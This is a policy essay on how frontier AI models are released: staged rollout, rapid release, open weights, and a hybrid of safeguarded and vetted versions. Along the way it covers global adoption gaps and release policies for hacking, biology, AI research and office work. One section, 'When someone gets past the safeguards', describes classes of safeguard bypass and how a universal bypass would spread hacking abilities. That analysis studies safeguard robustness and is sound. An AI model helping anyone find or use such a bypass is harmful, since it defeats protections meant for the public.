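Microsoft wrote that AI adoption grew nearly twice as fast in the Global North as in the Global South during 2025, which is true in percentage points, though both grew by about 8% relative to where they started. The ratio between them has hardly changed since. If the South keeps growing at the same proportional rate, it will reach the North's current level in about three years. For comparison, Mythos 5's lead over open-weight models in hacking lasted about 21 weeks.

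The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) counts users differently. Its report *The Next Great Divergence* puts the number of AI users at 1.2 billion after three years, with nearly 70% of them in developing countries. But it also reports that two in three people use AI in some rich economies, while only about 5% do in many poor ones. Both findings can be true because most of the world's people live in developing countries. Microsoft's averages also imply that about 68% of users are in the Global South.

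These figures are a poor guide to how well people use AI, because someone who asks a chatbot one question in three months counts the same as someone who programs with AI every day. Misra, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Measuring AI Diffusion* that Microsoft bases its measure on anonymised data from its own products, adjusted for differences in access to devices and mobile use. The measure covers 147 economies, but Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) notes that it is less certain for Russia, Iran and parts of China.

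Anthropic's Economic Index shows where people use Claude most heavily, but doesn't cover other AI models. It divides a country's share of Claude use by its share of the working-age population, so a score of 2 means twice as much use as its population would predict. In data from August 2025, Israel, Singapore, Australia, New Zealand and South Korea ranked highest, according to Campus Technology's *Anthropic Study Tracks AI Adoption Across Countries, Industries* (2025). The index mixes the two gaps, because low use in China, where Anthropic doesn't offer its models, partly reflects a lack of permission. By February 2026, Claude use was spreading but shifting toward simpler tasks, according to The Decoder, so the number of users may be a poor guide to how much they benefit.

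#### Two centuries of late arrivals

The difference between having a technology and using it intensively has mattered a great deal in the past. Comin and Mestieri (2018), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, studied how technologies spread between countries over the last two centuries. Poor countries at first adopted new technologies much later than rich ones. That delay shrank over time, but the difference in how intensively they used each technology grew.

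In their 2013 working paper, Comin and Mestieri estimated that these two changes together explain 80% of the divergence in incomes between rich and poor countries since 1820. In the published version, they attribute a significant part of the nineteenth-century divergence to late adoption, and the twentieth-century divergence to differences in how intensively countries used technology.

How intensively a country uses AI can matter much more than a short delay. Suppose full use of AI adds 10% to a country's income, with the gain building evenly over 20 years. One country starts now and reaches full use. A second follows the same path six months later, and a third starts now but only ever gets half the benefit. The table compares the second and third countries with the first, as a share of their original income.

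| Country | Shortfall in year 10 | Shortfall in year 30 | Total loss over 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts six months late | 0.25% | None | 5% of one year's income |
| Starts on time, gets half the benefit | 2.5% | 5% | One full year's income |

In this example, using AI at low intensity lowers national income 20 times as much as the delay does. If the developer staged every new model the same way, the late country would stay about 0.25% behind for as long as AI kept improving at that pace. This supports the view that a few months of staging do little harm to national incomes, provided that the wait doesn't reduce how intensively the country eventually uses AI.

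The historical comparison has limits. Comin and Mestieri's model treats patterns of technology use as a source of income differences, but poor countries may also use technologies less because they are poor. Also, most earlier technologies didn't help invent their successors. If AI speeds up AI research, a short delay could grow into a long one.

UNDP compares the risk to what happened after 1800. There was almost no income gap between regions then, but by 1900 the industrial powers had much higher incomes and longer lives than everyone else. Schellekens, UNDP's chief economist for Asia and the Pacific, begins the presentation *The Next Great Divergence* (2025) by warning against confident forecasts, and recalls Thomas Edison's prediction that films would replace books in schools.

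A country can also lose income in a way that neither gap explains. Suppose ten million workers in a country with no AI developers each spend $20 a month on a foreign model. They may get good value, but $2.4 billion a year goes abroad, along with the profits and much of the tax. The country also depends on the owner's government, as European banks learned when they could not get Mythos. Both problems would continue under rapid release because they come from foreign ownership of the model.

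### Gaps that would exist anyway

Supporters of staging can reply that most inequality in the use of AI has other causes, which releasing Mythos to everyone would not have changed. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* lists weak electricity, internet connections, data, skills, management and institutions as obstacles. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* estimates that nearly four billion people lack the basics needed to use AI. It also finds that, even after adjusting for income and internet access, adoption is low in countries such as Malawi and Laos, where most people speak languages with little digital text.

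This reply is convincing for the largest gaps, because a household without electricity loses nothing when a developer holds back its best model for five months. It doesn't work for organisations that had the skill and money to use the model but weren't allowed to, such as a well-staffed European bank or a small security company. They lose out mainly because access is restricted, even if they are a tiny fraction of everyone who goes without.

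Staging can also widen an existing adoption gap. Those choosing early users often prefer applicants who can use the model well, so organisations that are already ahead gain experience first. A company that doesn't know when it will get access has little reason to hire specialists or reorganise its work, so it may be unprepared when access comes. Announcing a date would reduce this problem, because the company could train its staff on older models while it waited.

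### Narrowing the gaps during a staged rollout

A developer could reserve some places in the first wave for weak defenders, but they would benefit little without practical help. In the example of 100 banks, suppose a well-staffed bank with early access has a 90% chance of protecting itself, while a poorly staffed bank with the same access has a 20% chance on its own and an 80% chance with a visiting engineer.

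| Who gets the 20 places | Banks protected early, on average |
|---|---|
| 20 well-staffed banks | 18 |
| 15 well-staffed and 5 poorly staffed banks | 14.5 |
| 15 well-staffed and 5 poorly staffed banks, with engineers | 17.5 |

If the five reserved places come with engineers, reserving them reduces early protection by the equivalent of only half a bank. The five well-staffed banks that lose their places can protect themselves once access opens. Most of the five poorly staffed banks couldn't do so even then without the engineers, who therefore protect about three banks that would otherwise have stayed exposed. However, if attackers keep up the same total effort, each bank that remains exposed faces slightly more attacks.

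Shared fixes reduce the harm from both gaps, though they narrow neither. As a condition of early access, a developer could require any member who repairs common software to send the repair to everyone else who maintains a version of it. Members could also publish what they learn about using the model, including test methods and common mistakes, which would narrow the adoption gap before the next wave starts. Some of this advice would also help attackers, so members might have to limit the more sensitive parts to vetted defenders.

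Subsidies help people who have the skill to use a model but not the money. At list price, giving 10,000 graduate students the $200-a-month subscription for a year would cost $24 million, or 2.4% of the $1 billion in credits that OpenAI promised to defenders in its Daybreak programme. The actual cost to OpenAI might be lower, depending on how much the students used the subscription. But subsidising models already on sale can't close the gap between people who have access to an unreleased model and those who don't, and it doesn't help anyone without a reliable internet connection.

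#### Sharing benefits with countries outside the coalition

Dario Amodei's proposed coalition would share AI's benefits in return for political support. Some countries would refuse, and their citizens might have no say in the decision. UNDP instead wants cooperation that doesn't depend on joining one side. Daily Tribune's *UNDP* (2026) reports that the agency called for investment in connectivity, skills, safeguards and computing power, and for cooperation on standards, safety and open models, so that AI becomes a shared public good.

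A staged rollout can include open models, even though nobody can take them back, because a country doesn't need the most dangerous model to benefit from AI. The World Bank argues that developing economies can gain most from affordable "small AI" for specific tasks, adapted to local languages and needs. A developer could release a small model that helps nurses or farmers while holding back one that can break into a bank's computers. The table lists the main things a coalition could share.

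| What outsiders receive | Gap it narrows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Repairs to common software | Neither, but reduces the harm from both | Doesn't cover software that only they use |
| Cheap use of a hosted model | Access gap, and the part of the adoption gap due to cost | The owner can withdraw it |
| Small open models in local languages | Adoption gap | Can't do everything the best models can |
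| Electricity, internet and training | Adoption gap | Takes years and costs a lot |
| A share of the profits | Neither, but replaces some lost income | The leader may stop paying |

Hosted use would be the most valuable of these to countries that already have skilled staff, and the riskiest to share with rivals. For the poorest countries, electricity and training would probably do more good than earlier access. They would also cost far more than developers have so far offered anyone. $1 billion comes to 25 cents for each of the four billion people who lack the basics.

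Governments outside the coalition may still doubt that the leader will keep its promises. Infrastructure is more secure than a promised share of profits, because the leader could not easily take back power lines it had already built, even if it stopped paying for new ones.

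## Staged rollout compared with rapid release

In 2026, Anthropic gave defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview first. Most of the people who had to wait wanted a better model for programming, research or office work and had no plans to search for software flaws. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that Anthropic had at first considered no existing safeguards good enough for such a model. Yet it was selling a public one, Claude Fable 5, nine weeks after Project Glasswing began. Staging was worthwhile only if the harm it prevented outweighed what everyone else lost by waiting those nine weeks.

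### The case for releasing at once

Staging delays the benefits of a new model, which can be large. According to Anthropic, the payments company Stripe used Fable 5 in early testing to carry out a migration across 50 million lines of code in a day, a job that would have taken a team more than two months. If the model saved ten million people an hour a week compared with the best one already on sale, a nine-week delay would lose 90 million hours of work, worth $4.5 billion at $50 an hour. To justify the delay, staging would have to prevent at least that much expected damage, for example by cutting the chance of a $50 billion attack by nine percentage points. The loss would be far greater for a model that saved lives, which is the case Bostrom considered.

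Developers can't always serve everyone on the first day. Anthropic was short of computing capacity when it launched Fable 5, so it planned to include the model in subscriptions for two weeks and then charge extra until it had more capacity. If it had released the model in April, price and capacity would probably have kept some people waiting anyway.

Rapid release also lets more people look for flaws. Suppose each person who searches with a new model has a 1% chance of finding a given software flaw within three months. A first wave of 200 searchers would have an 87% chance of finding it, while 2,000 searchers after a rapid release would almost certainly find it. But if 20 of those 2,000 were criminals, there would be an 18% chance that at least one of them found it too. Rapid release therefore uncovers more flaws than staging, but it also reveals more of them to attackers before owners can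 install a fix. An undiscovered flaw does no harm until an attacker gets a comparable model, so this example favours staging as long as the first wave works faster than imitators do.

Extra searchers are also less useful when flaws are found faster than they can be fixed, as happened to the volunteers who received Glasswing's reports. The argument for rapid release is stronger for private code, because only its owner can search it. The first wave can't examine the systems of a bank that isn't a member.

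#### Removing the gatekeeper

Under rapid release, nobody chooses who gets access first, so nobody can sell early access or give it to political allies. But someone still controls access to a hosted model. Fable 5 was already on general sale when the US order of 12 June took it offline. The law firm Greenberg Traurig later advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they needed their own controls on users' nationality, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

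Only open weights remove the gatekeeper completely. Meta, NVIDIA and Hugging Face are among the companies that favour them. Toh and Jain oppose open weights for the most capable models but acknowledge their benefits. Users can run a model privately, adapt it to neglected languages, audit it independently and rely less on a few suppliers. Privacy matters to defenders in particular. With Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic introduced a rule that it would keep customers' data for 30 days to look for misuse, which might deter a bank from showing either model its private code. Anthropic later developed a system that keeps this data on the customer's own infrastructure, but a bank running an open-weight model could keep its code private from the start.

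Toh and Jain mainly object that safety tests on the original model reveal little about modified versions. Anyone can retrain an open-weight model, merge it with others or connect it to new tools, then post the result without testing it. They cite a 2024 US government report that found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights, but recommended preparing to act as capabilities grew. The evidence for restrictions is stronger now that Kimi K3.1 Pro has matched Mythos 5 in simulated attacks, though nobody can recall the copies of Kimi that people have already downloaded.

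Open weights may also spread power less widely than their supporters hope. In a foreword to *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, 2026), Tshilidzi Marwala, rector of the United Nations University, points out that an openly licensed system can still be unusable for people who lack the data, computing power and expertise to run it. A hospital with two IT staff might get more from a hosted model than from open weights.

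#### Small steps and strong defences

Another argument for early release is that society adapts more easily to many small steps than to one large jump. OpenAI calls releasing systems in small steps iterative deployment. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, the company says it once expected artificial general intelligence to arrive in a sudden leap, and treated GPT-2 with great caution partly as practice for that moment. It now expects a series of increasingly useful systems, in which developers learn from the use of each one how to make the next one safer.

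This argument supports frequent releases better than immediate ones. If every model reached the public nine weeks late, the steps between models would stay the same size. They would become larger only if a developer held back several models and then released the best of them. Iterative deployment also prepares people poorly for a sudden jump in capability, such as Mythos Preview's jump in the ability to exploit flaws, because the previous model gives them little relevant experience. OpenAI itself allows for limiting a model to trusted users if the risks become unacceptable, and warns that lessons from earlier models may not be enough to decide how to handle later ones.

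The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), want governments to concentrate on resilience instead of trying to keep dangerous models away from people who would misuse them. Resilience means strengthening society's defences against misuse so that they work wherever the attacker got the model. For example, an email filter can stop a fraudulent message whether a person or an AI wrote it. They worry that restricting models would concentrate power and create a system that fails badly if a dangerous model gets out anyway.

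Staged rollout is compatible with resilience if organisations use the delay to improve their defences. The two conflict when defenders need the withheld model to test those defences, as Germany's central bank complained in April.

### One model with two sets of safeguards

Since June 2026, Anthropic has avoided most of the delay of a staged rollout by offering the same underlying model in two versions. Fable is available to everyone, and Mythos, which has fewer safeguards, is available to vetted users. This combines rapid release for most tasks with vetted access for the rest.

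Fable's safeguards include classifiers, separate AI systems that check requests and answers for signs of danger. If a classifier flags a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, or an apparent attempt to copy the model's abilities, a less capable Claude model answers instead, and Anthropic notifies the user. At launch, this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Anthropic says Fable 5 performed about as well as Mythos 5 in the rest. Both models cost less than half as much as Mythos Preview, and the lower price helps defenders who have many systems to check.

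Anthropic deliberately blocks many requests that are probably harmless to reduce the chance that a dangerous one gets through. Suppose people start ten million sessions a day, the classifiers interrupt 5% of them, and one session in 100,000 is malicious. Even if the classifiers catch every malicious session, they interrupt 500,000 sessions to stop 100. Nearly all of the interrupted sessions belong to people with honest purposes, including biologists and security engineers whose work might protect the public.

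A developer using the hybrid can widen access by task as well as by user. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked because waiting for more precise classifiers would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months. It then rewrote its rules with expert advice and retrained the classifier. In August this reduced biology-related interruptions by about 85%, mainly by allowing everyday questions about health and education.

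Access for security work widened in a similar way. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* announced that the September version could look for software flaws, though Anthropic still blocked writing exploits and scanning compiled programs. General users could therefore search for flaws with Anthropic's best model almost five months after Glasswing's first members began doing so with Mythos Preview. By November the public no longer had to wait for the rest of the model either, as *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) offered Fable 5.2 to everyone while inviting security and biomedical organisations to apply for Mythos 5.2. Vetted defenders still have a head start, but only in the tasks that Fable blocks.

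The hybrid doesn't settle who should get the less restricted version. At launch, Mythos 5.1 was available only to certain American organisations. A European defender could buy Fable 5.1 the same day but could not use it to build an exploit to prove a flaw was serious.

### When someone gets past the safeguards

In a staged rollout, an attacker has to pass the vetting or take over a member's account, whereas with the hybrid any customer can try to get around the safeguards and share any method that works. Anthropic distinguishes three kinds of bypass. Minor ones unlock requests it had blocked only as a precaution, narrow ones unlock a specific harmful behaviour, and universal ones unlock a whole class of harmful behaviours. A universal bypass of the hacking safeguards would give anyone who knew it much the same hacking abilities as a Mythos user.

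Fable 5's safeguards did well in tests before launch. Outside researchers in a bounty programme found no universal bypass in more than 1,000 hours, though the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic thinks completely preventing universal bypasses is probably impossible. It aims to make them so slow and costly that it can detect and stop them before anyone uses them on a large scale.

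Fast detection matters because an attacker keeps any exploit written before the developer closes the bypass. *The Oracle's Gambit* estimated that an attacker with Mythos Preview has a 26% chance each week of writing an exploit for a flaw it has found. If a bypass lasted four weeks, the chance would be 70%. Ten attackers working independently, each on a different flaw, would have a 95% chance of producing at least one exploit in a week. A bypass that spreads quickly could therefore do lasting damage even if the developer closes it within days.

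Independent tests of the safeguards are therefore especially important for the hybrid. Anthropic hired two outside organisations to test Fable 5.1's hacking safeguards and reported no evidence of a critical bypass. But in September, Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that the company had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute. Hired testers may be just as skilled, but a public institute depends less on the developer and can more easily publish an unfavourable result.

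### Five release policies compared

The table below compares the main options, assuming the developer has ordinary safeguards at launch. The entries are judgements based on the evidence so far.

| Policy | Protection gained | Benefit delayed | Power concentrated | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staged rollout | A head start for defenders, if they use it to help others | Weeks or months for everyone outside the first wave | High during the early waves | The developer can stop or slow later waves |
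| Rapid release of a hosted model | No head start, but every defender can begin at once | None, apart from limits on capacity | Moderate, because the developer and its government can cut off access | The developer can withdraw the model, but not what users have made with it |
| Open weights | No head start, and attackers can remove safeguards | None for people with enough computing power and skill | Low, though owners of large computers gain most | None |
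| Hybrid | A head start in blocked tasks, for as long as the safeguards hold | Little for most users, but more for security staff and biologists without vetted access | Moderate, and high for the blocked tasks | The developer can tighten safeguards or withdraw access |
| Embargo | Attackers must wait for an imitation or theft, but so must outside defenders | All of it | Highest, because only the developer has the model | The developer can release the model later |

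The hybrid compares well while its safeguards hold. If someone finds a universal bypass, the hybrid protects people about as badly as a rapid release with weak safeguards, at least until the developer fixes it. In the game by Landolt and his co-authors, a temporary head start for defenders did better than both rapid release and an embargo, but the game did not include the ordinary users whose losses appear in the third column.

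A developer that is unsure about a model's dangers has a reason to delay publishing the weights, since it can publish them later but can't take them back. However, a developer that gains an advantage from exclusive use may be reluctant to release them even when it could.

### Why the answer depends on the capability

The effects of staged rollout and rapid release depend on the capability. For each one, a developer should ask whether early users' work protects others, whether that protection arrives in time, and whether early users gain an advantage that keeps growing.

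#### Finding software flaws

Early users of the model protect others when they repair shared software. Their repairs can reach a browser's users during the head start, but often won't reach a hospital's scanners in time. The advantage of having the model first probably won't grow much, because fewer easy flaws remain over time and imitators catch up within months.

Cheaper models catch up quickly. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that the company's mid-range model, Opus 5.5, scored 81.3% with its safeguards off on a test of rediscovering known flaws, compared with 78.3% for Mythos 5.1 and 89.6% for Mythos 5.2. A developer that restricts hacking abilities in its best model soon has to restrict them in its everyday models. A staged rollout over a few months suits these abilities, with flaw-finding opened to everyone before exploit-writing.

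#### Designing biological agents

A biologist with early access may design a medicine that eventually helps millions of people, but that medicine won't necessarily protect them from a pathogen that someone else designs with the same model. A vaccine against one virus may not work against the next, whereas a software patch removes a flaw from every machine that installs it. Biological defences also take longer to develop. The first Covid-19 vaccine to complete large trials won approval almost 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome, which was exceptionally fast. Mythos 5's lead over open-weight models in hacking lasted less than half as long, from June to November. If the lead in biology is similar, it is too short to develop and approve a vaccine.

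Restrictions can still keep the capability away from attackers, but they also keep it from researchers who could put it to good use. When Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 on designing proteins that bind to 12 chosen targets, an early step in developing many drugs, nearly half of the designs worked, compared with a typical success rate of 10% to 15%. Early access could give a laboratory patents and useful data, though probably not a lead that keeps growing.

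Good uses are also hard to separate from bad ones. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic parts of snake venom. Vetted access with no set date for general release suits this kind of research, while everyone can still ask the model ordinary health questions. Developers could reconsider if vaccine production or other defences became much faster.

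#### Automating AI research

Speeding up AI research doesn't protect anyone by itself. Early users could help others by doing safety research and sharing the results, but nobody can predict how long that work would take.

The advantage could compound, because a lab might use each improvement to produce the next one faster. Suppose a lab with the model works at 1 + 0.1x times normal speed, where x is its progress so far in months of ordinary research. After t months it has made 10 × (e^(0.1t) − 1) months of progress, while a lab without the model has made t.

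| Length of exclusive use | Lead over a lab without the model |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.5 months of ordinary research |
| 6 months | 2.2 months |
| 12 months | 11.2 months |

In an example with invented growth rates, doubling one lab's exclusive use of a model from six months to twelve makes its lead about five times as large. If the second lab then gets the original model and has to improve it alone, the gap keeps growing by about 10% a month. The gap stops growing if both labs can always use the leader's latest model. In practice, a shortage of chips or good ideas could slow the leader down.

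An embargo would be a poor answer to this problem, because the developer could still use the model and would keep its whole lead. Rapid release would narrow the lead but speed up every lab, including careless ones. Limits on developers' internal use of a model would address the danger more directly than any rule about customers. Some of the capability is already on general sale, since Anthropic recommends Fable 5.2 for running machine-learning experiments and improving on the results.

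#### Ordinary office work

A bank that uses early access to a model to write reports faster doesn't make other banks safer, and it has nothing to repair before the others get the model. Its advantage may grow as staff gain experience and customers stay, but much more slowly than a research lead might. Withholding the model would also achieve little when rivals sell something similar. On AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, Fable 5.2 scored 51.4% and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 53.9%.

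The pace of change may still be hard on workers. On the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI on real freelance projects, Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, up from 17.9% for the version released about ten weeks earlier. But a delay of a few months would probably only postpone most of the workers' losses. Rapid release, with help for people who lose income, is the better policy for office work.

#### One model, four answers

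No single release policy suits all four capabilities.

| Capability | Does early users' work protect others? | Is it fast enough? | Does their advantage compound? | Suitable policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding software flaws | Yes, through shared software | For some systems | Little | Staged rollout over months |
| Designing biological agents | Only partly | Usually not | Somewhat | Vetted access with no set end date |
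| Automating AI research | Only if they share safety work | Unknown | Possibly a great deal | Limits on the developer's own use |
| Ordinary office work | No | Nothing to repair | Slowly | Rapid release |

The same model can now do all of these things, so a single release date will be wrong for at least some of them. The hybrid avoids this problem for hacking and biology because classifiers can recognise most requests about exploits or viruses. AI research is harder to separate from ordinary programming. A student, a hospital's software team and a rival lab might all ask for help making a training program run faster, and a classifier that blocked the lab's request would probably block the other two.
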